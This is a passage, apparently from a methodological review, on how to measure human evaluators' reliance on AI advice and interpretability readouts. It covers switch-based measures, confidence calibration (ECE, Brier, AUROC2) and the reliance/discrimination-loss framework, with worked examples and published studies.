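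Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowdworkers, with an average of about 309 participants, and seven used a simulated AI system. Half of the studies acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real use. These studies can't show whether an auditor who reads probe scores every day would change a verdict more or less readily than someone who sees an explanation for the first time. Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies track how reliance develops with repeated use.

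### When the help is a readout

An AI system's answer recommends a verdict, but many tool readouts don't, so agreement, switch fraction and weight of advice have no obvious meaning for them. For example, an evaluator might see that the features labelled "legal language" and "dates" were active while the model answered, but that list gives her no verdict to agree or disagree with. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same difficulty with language models, which may give arguments for two options at once or a good argument for a recommendation that the user rejects. They ask whether someone who accepts the argument but not the recommendation has relied on the model.

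One solution is to keep the model's output as the advice and show the readout between the two verdicts. All eight outcomes then keep their meaning, but RAIR and RSR no longer cover the most important one. An interpretability tool should above all help the evaluator notice errors she would otherwise have accepted, which means changing her verdict from accept to reject. Both measures exclude this outcome because her first verdict agreed with the model.

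The omission can make a better tool look worse. In the worked example, the evaluator loses 60 of the 120 errors she had caught and finds none of the 80 she had missed. If she instead lost 90 and found 30, her final detection rate would still be 30%, but her RSR would fall from 50% to 25%, and neither measure would show that the tool had helped her find 30 errors. A trial of an interpretability tool should therefore report the share of initially missed errors that the evaluator catches after seeing the readout, which is 0 of 80 in the worked example. It should also report how many correct outputs she first accepted and then rejected, since a tool that makes people suspicious of everything will also lead them to some missed errors.

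If a readout points towards a verdict, the experimenter can treat it as advice. For example, a deception probe with a fixed threshold recommends rejection when it flags an output and acceptance when it doesn't. RAIR then measures how often the evaluator switches from a wrong verdict to the probe's correct one, and RSR measures how often she keeps a correct verdict when the probe is wrong. The experimenter has to fix the threshold before the trial, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make almost any verdict agree with the probe.

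### Showing the parts behind a verdict

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a display that resembles a tool readout. The 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. All of them saw an AI verdict based on a car's photographs and specifications together, and half also saw partial verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The idea was that people would follow the overall verdict when the two partial verdicts agreed and look more closely when they didn't.

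Showing the parts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.074$). The paper calls this share appropriate reliance, but with one verdict per car it is the same as accuracy. The increase was small because participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The second change comes from an exploratory analysis and is only just significant ($p = 0.040$), so it needs repeating. If both changes are real, the display raises accuracy whenever the AI system is right more than about 55% of the time, but people catch fewer of its errors.

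The effect came entirely from cars where the two partial verdicts agreed. When participants could see the agreement, they followed correct advice more often (80.0% of the time versus 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). Seeing disagreement made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants couldn't learn this because they got no feedback, and in ordinary life agreement between two sources often is good evidence.

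An evaluator may react the same way to several probe scores that all look reassuring. In the car study, both partial verdicts came from the same model, so they could share a mistake, as could probes that read the same activations.

The study can't show how many participants changed their minds, because they gave only one verdict per car, with the advice already in view. It also had no group that judged the cars without AI help. A two-stage version, with one verdict before the advice and one after, would show whether visible agreement persuades people who had doubts or only reassures those who already agreed.

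### First opinions and the use of help

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured participants' opinions before and after they received help, and told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and few participants could answer them alone.

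In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions with two options. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to a language model, and then gave a final probability. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and it was right on three of the four questions. Participants gave the model's answer a probability of about 53% before the conversation and about 81% afterwards. They were somewhat selective, since the conversation multiplied the odds they put on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

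Most of this movement was reasonable. Someone who thinks an answer is 53% likely to be correct, then learns that a model with 75% accuracy chose it, should raise her estimate to about 77%. Participants raised theirs only slightly more than that. Their final accuracy was 71%, up from 55%, but below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the model's answer.

Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other half, and they were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but their improvement was not significantly greater in the planned tests.

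Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model gave arguments for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Counting every right answer on these questions as resistance to wrong advice would therefore credit some participants who received no wrong advice. When the help is a conversation, an experimenter has to score the advice each person received.

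In the second experiment, the 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, giving a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of research questions from the model for checking its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, and in the first wave of participants the group with the list did significantly worse. Experts had judged that, for every wrong answer, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

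These results fit confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe, but they fit deference to a mostly reliable model almost as well. The experiments also can't show whether giving a first estimate made people more or less open to the model, because every participant in the main groups gave one.

First opinions matter more when people know something about the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

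Someone who follows this strategy will score well on both RAIR and RSR without checking any arguments, because she corrects her mistakes by deferring and resists wrong advice when she already knew the answer. The strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. In a trial of an interpretability tool, the experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing outputs on which evaluators' first verdicts are close to chance. A high RSR is then more likely to reflect what they saw in the readout.

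## Evaluator confidence and its calibration

An interpretability readout can make an evaluator more confident in a verdict without changing it. Counting changed verdicts misses this effect, which matters to organisations that can't re-check everything and so re-check the verdicts their evaluators doubted. A wrong rejection may come to light when someone redoes the work, but an error that the evaluator confidently accepted goes into use, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

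An evaluator's confidence here means the probability she assigns to her verdict being right. She is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts she rates at 80% are right. Her confidence has resolution if it is higher for her right verdicts than for her wrong ones. An evaluator who is right 72% of the time and always reports 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are no help in choosing which verdicts to re-check. If she instead reported 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one, she would be badly calibrated, but her ratings would identify every mistake.

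### Scoring the worked example

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example rates her confidence in each verdict. With the tool, her average confidence rises from 74% to 88% and her accuracy from 72% to 78%, so she is more accurate but her overconfidence grows from 2 points to 10. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a real experiment with a similar pattern, in which people who used AI gained about 3 points but overestimated their performance by about 4.

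Calculating anything beyond this gap requires grouping the verdicts by stated confidence. For simplicity, the evaluator uses only two confidence levels in each condition.

| | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60% | 300 | 58% |
| | 80% | 700 | 78% |
| With the tool | 80% | 200 | 74% |
| | 90% | 800 | 79% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between stated confidence and the share of right verdicts, weighted by the size of each group. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ verdicts, with confidence $f_k$ and a share $r_k$ right, then

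$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - r_k|$$

The tool raises it from 0.02 to 0.10. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so researchers should report the direction as well.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If every verdict in a group has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms, where $\bar r$ is overall accuracy:

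$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - r_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k - \bar r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar r(1-\bar r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The last term depends only on how often the evaluator is right.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.0004 | 0.0104 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0084 | 0.0004 |
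| Uncertainty | 0.2016 | 0.1716 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1936 | 0.1816 |

Her Brier score improves with the tool even though her confidence has become worse calibrated and almost uninformative. The improvement comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which falls because she is right more often, and she is right more often mostly because she accepts more. In a study that reports only the total Brier score, deference can therefore improve the result, just as it can improve accuracy.

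AUROC2, the area under the ROC curve for confidence against correctness, measures resolution separately. It is the probability that the evaluator was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The "2" means it measures how well she judges her own verdicts, whereas the ordinary ROC curve shows how well she judges the outputs. In the example, AUROC2 falls from 0.60 to 0.52, barely above chance.

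AUROC2 also tends to rise with $d'$, because people can more easily tell which of their verdicts are correct when the outputs are easier to tell apart. Psychologists therefore estimate meta-$d'$, the $d'$ that an evaluator would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if her ratings used all the evidence behind her verdicts. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to her actual $d'$ is near 1 when her ratings use all of that evidence, and lower when they use only some of it. If a tool lowers both $d'$ and AUROC2 but leaves the ratio unchanged, the evaluator is worse at telling the outputs apart, but her confidence ratings use the evidence she has as fully as before. Estimating meta-$d'$ requires fitting a model to many graded ratings per person, and the usual version assumes two curves of equal width, as $d'$ does.

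### Confidence in each kind of verdict

An overall calibration figure can look good even when the evaluator is very confident in the errors she accepts. The next table splits the same ratings by cell. The last row shows what would happen if someone told her she was overconfident and she lowered every rating by ten points.

| Average confidence | Correct acceptances | Misses | False alarms | Detections | All verdicts | Accuracy |
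|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 76% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 74% | 72% |
| With the tool | 88% | 89% | 85% | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| With the tool, ratings lowered | 78% | 79% | 75% | 75% | 78% | 78% |

In the last row her average confidence equals her accuracy, and her ECE is only 0.016. Yet her confidence is 79% on the 140 errors she accepted, slightly higher than on the good outputs. She is also about 75% confident in her rejections, although only 43% of them are right. The average doesn't show this overconfidence because slight underconfidence in her many acceptances cancels it out.

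A miss is a wrong verdict, so any confidence in it is too high in hindsight. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator will be wrong on one in five of the verdicts she rates at 80%. The useful comparison is therefore between confidence in misses and confidence in correct acceptances. Evaluators were 5 points less confident in misses than in correct acceptances without the tool, but no less confident in misses with it.

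The difference matters once someone uses the ratings to decide what to re-check. Suppose a second reviewer who never errs re-checks every verdict to which the evaluator gave the lower of her two confidence levels. Without the tool, he re-checks 300 verdicts and finds 36 of the 80 misses, so 44 get through. With the tool, he re-checks 200 verdicts and finds 14 of the 140 misses, so 126 get through. He would have found about 28 by picking 200 verdicts at random. Her AUROC2 of 0.52 doesn't show this, because it pools acceptances with rejections. Among her acceptances alone, it is 0.47.

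A fixed threshold does even worse. If the rule were to re-check any verdict below 75%, the reviewer would still see 300 verdicts without the tool. With the tool, the reviewer would see none, and all 140 errors would get through. An organisation that introduces an interpretability tool therefore needs to set a new threshold, using outputs it already knows to be correct or incorrect.

Language models' confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published values of the area under the ROC curve mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example of such a model, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean withholding more than half of the valid answers. An evaluator whose confidence separates right from wrong less well would have to withhold an even larger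 share of her sound verdicts to reduce her errors as much.

### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the calibration and discrimination of people reading a model's explanations. Across its two main experiments, 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. They saw the question and the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

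| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (ECE, lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, standard explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Area under the curve (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, standard explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
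| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Participants who read standard explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.59. Because they rated the model's answers and not their own verdicts, the AUC corresponds to sensitivity. By the formula used earlier for $d'$, their AUC gives a $d'$ of about 0.3, while the model's confidence scores, with an AUC of 0.75, give 0.95. The confidence scores contained information about the model's errors that the explanations did not convey.

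In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths that began by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence closely followed this wording and was also higher after longer explanations, but longer explanations didn't make them better at spotting wrong answers. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating only the answer and the level of certainty. Both are low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

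The rows for matched wording include only the ratings where the wording happened to match. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "somewhat sure" to get the best result on the same data, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with standard explanations (an area of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20). This is encouraging for interpretability tools, since matched wording works rather like a probe score put into words.

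Better-informed confidence did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They could sense that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. An evaluator who only accepts or rejects answers doesn't need to know a better one, so she could gain more from the same information.

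The size of the overconfidence depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 63% of the experiment's questions correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions from which they were drawn. If people rated typical questions the same way, they would look much less overconfident, and perhaps underconfident. Most trials add extra wrong outputs, which will exaggerate overconfidence in the same way. The researchers calculated ECE for whole groups because each person gave too few ratings, so one person's overconfidence could offset another's underconfidence.

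### Confidence after advice and explanations

Results differ across studies that compare confidence with and without explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in three steps. Seeing the AI system's answer made them more accurate but left their confidence about the same, at 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed flat. The rise did not depend significantly on whether the system was right, although a study this small could easily miss such a difference.

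Sun reports no rise in confidence from explanations in what appears to be the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict and 5.78 with one of the system's uncertainty. Participants were only slightly more confident when the system's advice was right than when it was wrong, averaging 5.86 and 5.70 in the group without explanations. The system's stated certainty had a clearer effect on confidence. Participants could also open the source documents, which may have mattered more to them than the explanations.

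*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) examined confidence after good and bad decisions about whether to follow advice. Its 400 crowdworkers answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with high-uncertainty words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice.

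On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions (following bad advice or ignoring good advice) than after right ones. The difference was significant across all groups ($p = 0.02$), but highlighting was the only individual group in which it was significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that people's confidence was poorly calibrated, but a general boost in confidence from agreeing with the model could also produce this result, even if people judged good and bad advice equally well. Participants gained more confidence when they followed the advice, and the reported reliance rates imply that following made up a larger share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones.

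Comparing only participants who followed the advice removes this problem but leaves little evidence. With the disclaimer, confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice ($p = 0.04$), as it should. The other groups showed no significant difference, and the bean estimates were mostly inconclusive. With this many comparisons, one or two would reach significance by chance.

There is stronger evidence that AI advice raises confidence whether or not it comes with an explanation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people planned events and were randomly assigned to see AI advice or not. Those who saw it became more confident in the AI system and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI-written plan, and people who relied on the advice often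 failed to notice that it was missing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, in which consulting an AI system raised confidence even when it led people to wrong answers.

The largest shift in confidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which studied bad advice by asking people about small visual details in films, which the language model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, access to the model raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%. Declining to answer plays the same role here as sending a case to a second reviewer, so the participants who most needed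 to defer had almost stopped doing so.

### How to ask for confidence

Most of these studies measured confidence on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. These scales can show that confidence went up but not whether it was too high, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. To measure calibration, the experimenter has to ask for probabilities.

Asking evaluators for the probability that an output is wrong is better than asking how confident they are in their verdict. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, an evaluator should reject any output with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, including some that she thinks are probably fine. In those cases she can't accurately report her confidence on a scale from "50% sure" to "100% sure" of her verdict, because she thinks the output is less than 50% likely to be wrong.

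Participants also need a reason to answer honestly. Suppose an experimenter pays the stated confidence in dollars for a right verdict, and one dollar minus that amount for a wrong one. Someone who thinks her verdict is 70% likely to be right expects 58 cents if she says so, and 70 cents if she claims to be certain, so the rule pays her to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule is one under which honesty pays best. The Brier score gives one. If the payment is one dollar minus the squared error, and she believes the probability is $q$ but states $f$, her expected payment is

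$$1 - q(1-q) - (f-q)^2$$

This is highest when $f = q$. With $q = 0.7$, she expects 79 cents for honesty and 70 for claiming certainty.

The incentive is weak near the optimum, though, since saying 80% instead of 70% costs her only one cent. Risk-averse people may also shade their answers towards 50% to avoid a very low payment. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize reduces that problem but requires longer instructions. A scoring rule also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, so an evaluator who is misled by a reassuring readout will honestly report high confidence. Steyvers and colleagues paid a fixed sum, and Bo and colleagues paid bonuses for right answers, so neither gave people a direct reason to state their confidence accurately.

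Experimenters can also infer confidence from whether evaluators choose to escalate a case, instead of asking for a number. If a right verdict earns $R$, a wrong one costs $C$ and passing the case on pays nothing, the evaluator should give a verdict only if her chance of being right exceeds $C/(R+C)$. Marcoccia and colleagues set both $R$ and $C$ to 10 cents in some groups, so people should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with access to the model still declined just 2% of the questions and got about one in six right. Raising $C$ to four times $R$ would raise the threshold to 80%, and experimenters could estimate a person's confidence from her choices at several values of $C$.

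Asking evaluators how confident they are can change their behaviour. When participants had no access to the model and weren't paid for accuracy, they left 17% of questions unanswered in the experiment with confidence ratings, compared with 32% to 44% in the four similar experiments without them. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged people to guess. A trial that measures both confidence and escalation can ask only some evaluators for ratings and check whether the others escalate more.

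Blanchard and colleagues warn against using confidence or satisfaction as a substitute for appropriate reliance, and suggest recording what people do, such as which sources they open and which answers they revise. Confidence ratings are easy to collect from AI evaluators. The language models in *Beyond Accuracy* returned a rating from 0 to 100 with every verdict, so a researcher can score those ratings with ECE and AUROC2 in the same way as people's. However, a researcher cannot use payment to encourage a model to report its confidence honestly.

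## Splitting team accuracy into reliance loss and discrimination loss

With the tool, the evaluator in the worked example is right 78% of the time, two points less than someone who accepts everything. How well she used the readouts depends on how much information they contained about errors. If they contained almost none, 78% might be close to the best anyone could do with them, but if they contained a lot, she wasted most of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best attainable score and splits the evaluator's shortfall into reliance loss, from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

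### The best attainable score

The framework treats a decision as a choice between a person's recommendation and an AI system's. In the worked example, the model in effect recommends accepting every output, and the evaluator's first verdict is the person's recommendation. Her final verdict chooses between them. Both recommendations are to accept on the 680 outputs she first accepted, so she has a real choice only on the 320 she first rejected, of which 200 were correct and 120 wrong.

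With only two possible verdicts, the reliance level is the same as the switch fraction, which is 56% in the example:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here $a$ is the final verdict, $y^{AI}$ the AI system's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's.

The rational baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following whichever recommendation is better on average. The model is right on 80% of the outputs and the evaluator's first verdicts are right on 72%, so the baseline is 80%. A team that scores above the baseline achieves complementary performance, meaning it does better than either the evaluator or the model alone.

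The rational benchmark $R$ is the score of someone who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given the available evidence, and always picks the more likely one. Suppose the tool's readout can be reduced to a flag, which appears on 100 of the 120 disputed outputs that are wrong and 40 of the 200 that are correct.

| Disputed outputs | Wrong | Correct | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
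| Flagged | 100 | 40 | Reject (71% are wrong) |
| Not flagged | 20 | 160 | Accept (89% are correct) |

A rational evaluator gets 260 of the 320 right. With the 600 correct outputs that she accepted from the start, that makes 860 right verdicts, or 86%. In symbols, with $S(a)$ as the payoff of a choice (1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one) and $v$ as the evidence,

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[S(a)] \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[S(a) \mid v]\big] \qquad \Delta = R - R_\varnothing$$

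The baseline makes one choice for all outputs, while the benchmark makes a separate choice for each piece of evidence. The difference $\Delta$ is the value of rational complementation, the most anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations. In the example, it is 6 points.

Guo and colleagues define the appropriate reliance level as that of the rational evaluator, who here accepts 180 of the 320 disputed outputs. The evaluator in the example also accepted 180, so by this definition she neither over-relied nor under-relied on the model, although she let through 60 errors she had caught on her own.

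### The two losses

To separate the losses, Guo and colleagues add the score $R^m$ of a rational evaluator who has to keep the observed reliance level. She follows the model as often as the real evaluator did, but in the cases where it is most likely to be right. With $B$ as the real evaluator's score,

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

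The evaluator has the appropriate reliance level, so $R^m$ is 86% and her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (86 − 78) / 6 = 1.33, so the whole shortfall comes from choosing poorly which outputs to accept. Of the 180 disputed outputs she accepted, 60 were wrong, compared with 20 for the rational evaluator. Because her losses total more than 1, she would have done better by ignoring the evidence and following the model every time.

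The next table applies the formulas to other ways of handling the same 320 outputs.

| What the evaluator does | Disputed outputs accepted | $R^m$ | $B$ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the flag | 180 | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
| Same verdicts as in the example | 180 | 86% | 78% | 0 | 1.33 |
| Follows the flag, but accepts half of the flagged outputs at random | 250 | 83% | 83% | 0.50 | 0 |
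| Accepts everything | 320 | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps every first verdict | 0 | 72% | 72% | 2.33 | 0 |

Complete deference produces only reliance loss. Someone who makes the same choice every time never has to decide which cases to make it in, so zero discrimination loss is not evidence of skill. Against the same benchmark, the tool cut the evaluator's total loss from 2.33 to 1.33, but it replaced reliance loss with discrimination loss.

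The split matters because the two losses have different remedies. According to Guo and colleagues, people who misjudge how often an AI system is right may only need to know its accuracy on past cases. People who know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases may need stronger incentives, a display that makes them think first, or better information about each case. Guo and colleagues concede that a remedy for one loss will probably also affect the other.

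Discrimination loss resembles a low $d'$ but is narrower, because it covers only disagreements and measures lost payoff. RAIR and RSR cover the same 320 outputs but don't compare the evaluator's performance with what the evidence allowed. A rational evaluator would score 80% on RAIR and 83% on RSR, while the evaluator in the example scored 60% and 50%.

### How the benchmark changes the result

Without the flag, the evaluator knows only that she rejected an output the model endorses. Of these outputs, 62.5% are correct, so her best policy is to accept them all, which gives 80% accuracy overall. The benchmark then equals the baseline, so $\Delta$ is zero, and both losses are undefined because their formulas divide by $\Delta$.

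A small $\Delta$ also magnifies sampling error in the normalized losses. An accuracy of 78% on 1,000 outputs has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which becomes 0.43 when divided by a $\Delta$ of 6 points. Researchers should therefore also report the losses in percentage points, and measure evaluators with and without a tool against the same benchmark.

Real evaluators also see the output itself, which the framework counts as evidence. But no two texts are the same, so if a researcher estimates probabilities for each text from the trial's own data, every text comes out as either certainly right or certainly wrong. In the example, the rational evaluator then settles every dispute correctly, with perfect hindsight, which raises the benchmark to 92%. With $R^m$ at 90%, reliance loss becomes 0.17 and discrimination loss 1.00.

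Guo and colleagues use this hindsight figure as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they sort similar cases into groups and find the best choice for each group, using held-out data to check that the groups aren't too fine. The true benchmark lies between the two bounds, and the gap could be wide for long texts.

Discrimination loss depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence. The rational evaluator who follows the flag scores 86% but rejects only 100 of the 200 wrong outputs, 20 fewer than the evaluator rejected on her own. If a miss counts as much as four false alarms, following her first verdicts is better than following the model, so the baseline is the weighted loss of those verdicts, 520. Following the flag lowers the loss to 440, while the evaluator's real verdicts raise it to 640, which gives a discrimination loss of 2.5. If a miss is more than eight times as bad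 as a false alarm, the best policy is to keep all of her original rejections, and the flag doesn't help.

The framework also leaves out the 80 wrong outputs that the evaluator accepted at first. Because both recommendations favour accepting, she has no way to reject these outputs, even if the tool flags them. Suppose the tool flags outputs here at the same rates, catching about 67 of the 80 wrong ones and flagging 120 of the 600 correct ones. Rejecting the flagged outputs would be worthwhile if a miss were at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The benchmark therefore understates what an interpretability tool could contribute when errors are serious.

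### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, including Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, in which the model was far more accurate than people. The baseline exceeded participants' scores in every condition, and the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Participants' own judgments added so little that even a perfectly rational team could hardly have beaten the model, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance.

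Participants in that study who saw the model's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the influential words highlighted, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't be used to identify the ones the model gets wrong. Seeing it may have helped people compare the model's accuracy with their own certainty, so that they overruled the model only when they felt sure.

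On the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants beat the baseline in every condition but closed only a small part of the gap between it and the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because participants relied on the system too much. Participants did follow the system more often than a rational person would have, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Almost all of their loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, and no explanation reduced that loss significantly. Making these participants more sceptical would therefore have improved their accuracy very little.

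The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, helps show whether giving a first verdict changes how people use the help, which studies of changed verdicts left open. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, either with the AI system's recommendation visible from the start or after first making their own prediction. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that predicting first helps people follow advice about as often as they should, but doesn't help them choose the right cases. The group that saw the recommendation from the start never gave an independent prediction, so its benchmark is harder to interpret.

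All three re-analyses use the hindsight benchmark, which inflates discrimination loss because it counts every error that looks avoidable as poor discrimination, including errors that nobody could have spotted from the evidence. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with the grouped version.

### How often teams beat their better member

Teams of people and AI systems rarely seem to outperform both of their members. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that these teams did worse on average than the better member alone (reported in Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*). About half of the studies in the meta-analysis provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, *Explanations are a Means to an End*). Jain and colleagues cite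 the same meta-analysis as showing that gains are likelier when people outperform the AI system or when the system does only part of the task.

Many individual teams can gain even when teams lose on average. The comparison also favours the better member over the team if researchers pick that member by its score in the same experiment, because they are taking the higher of two noisy measurements.

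To account for the pattern, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only if it makes the answer easier to check. An AI system can show that a maze has a solution by drawing a path to the exit, which a person can trace in seconds without solving the maze. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check, because they show what influenced the prediction but not whether it was right.

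Fok and Weld's table lists 29 combinations of study and task. In 21, people with explanations did not outperform both people alone and the AI system alone. In three they did, but they also did with only the system's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, explanations produced complementary performance, and the explanations in all five let people check the answer. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already public, so the link between checking and complementary performance may be weaker than it looks. A probe score probably wouldn't let people check the answer, though Fok and Weld expect explanations of that kind to be more useful for debugging and auditing a model than for judging single answers.

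Some of the clearest gains come from dividing the work between people and AI. Jain and colleagues used the AI fact-checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority verdict of several people on the other 280. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, and on 91.3% when people saw the search results and evidence, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly inflated, but a range of other thresholds also worked.

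In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the same approach raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI system was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, so dividing the items perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The rule gained only 0.4 of the 8.9 available points because the system was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

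### Grading outcomes and grading strategies

Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance outcome-graded because it depends on whether the recommendation was right, and they object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications with the same AI recommendation, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Under the outcome-graded definition, relying on the system would be appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though no one could have told them apart beforehand.

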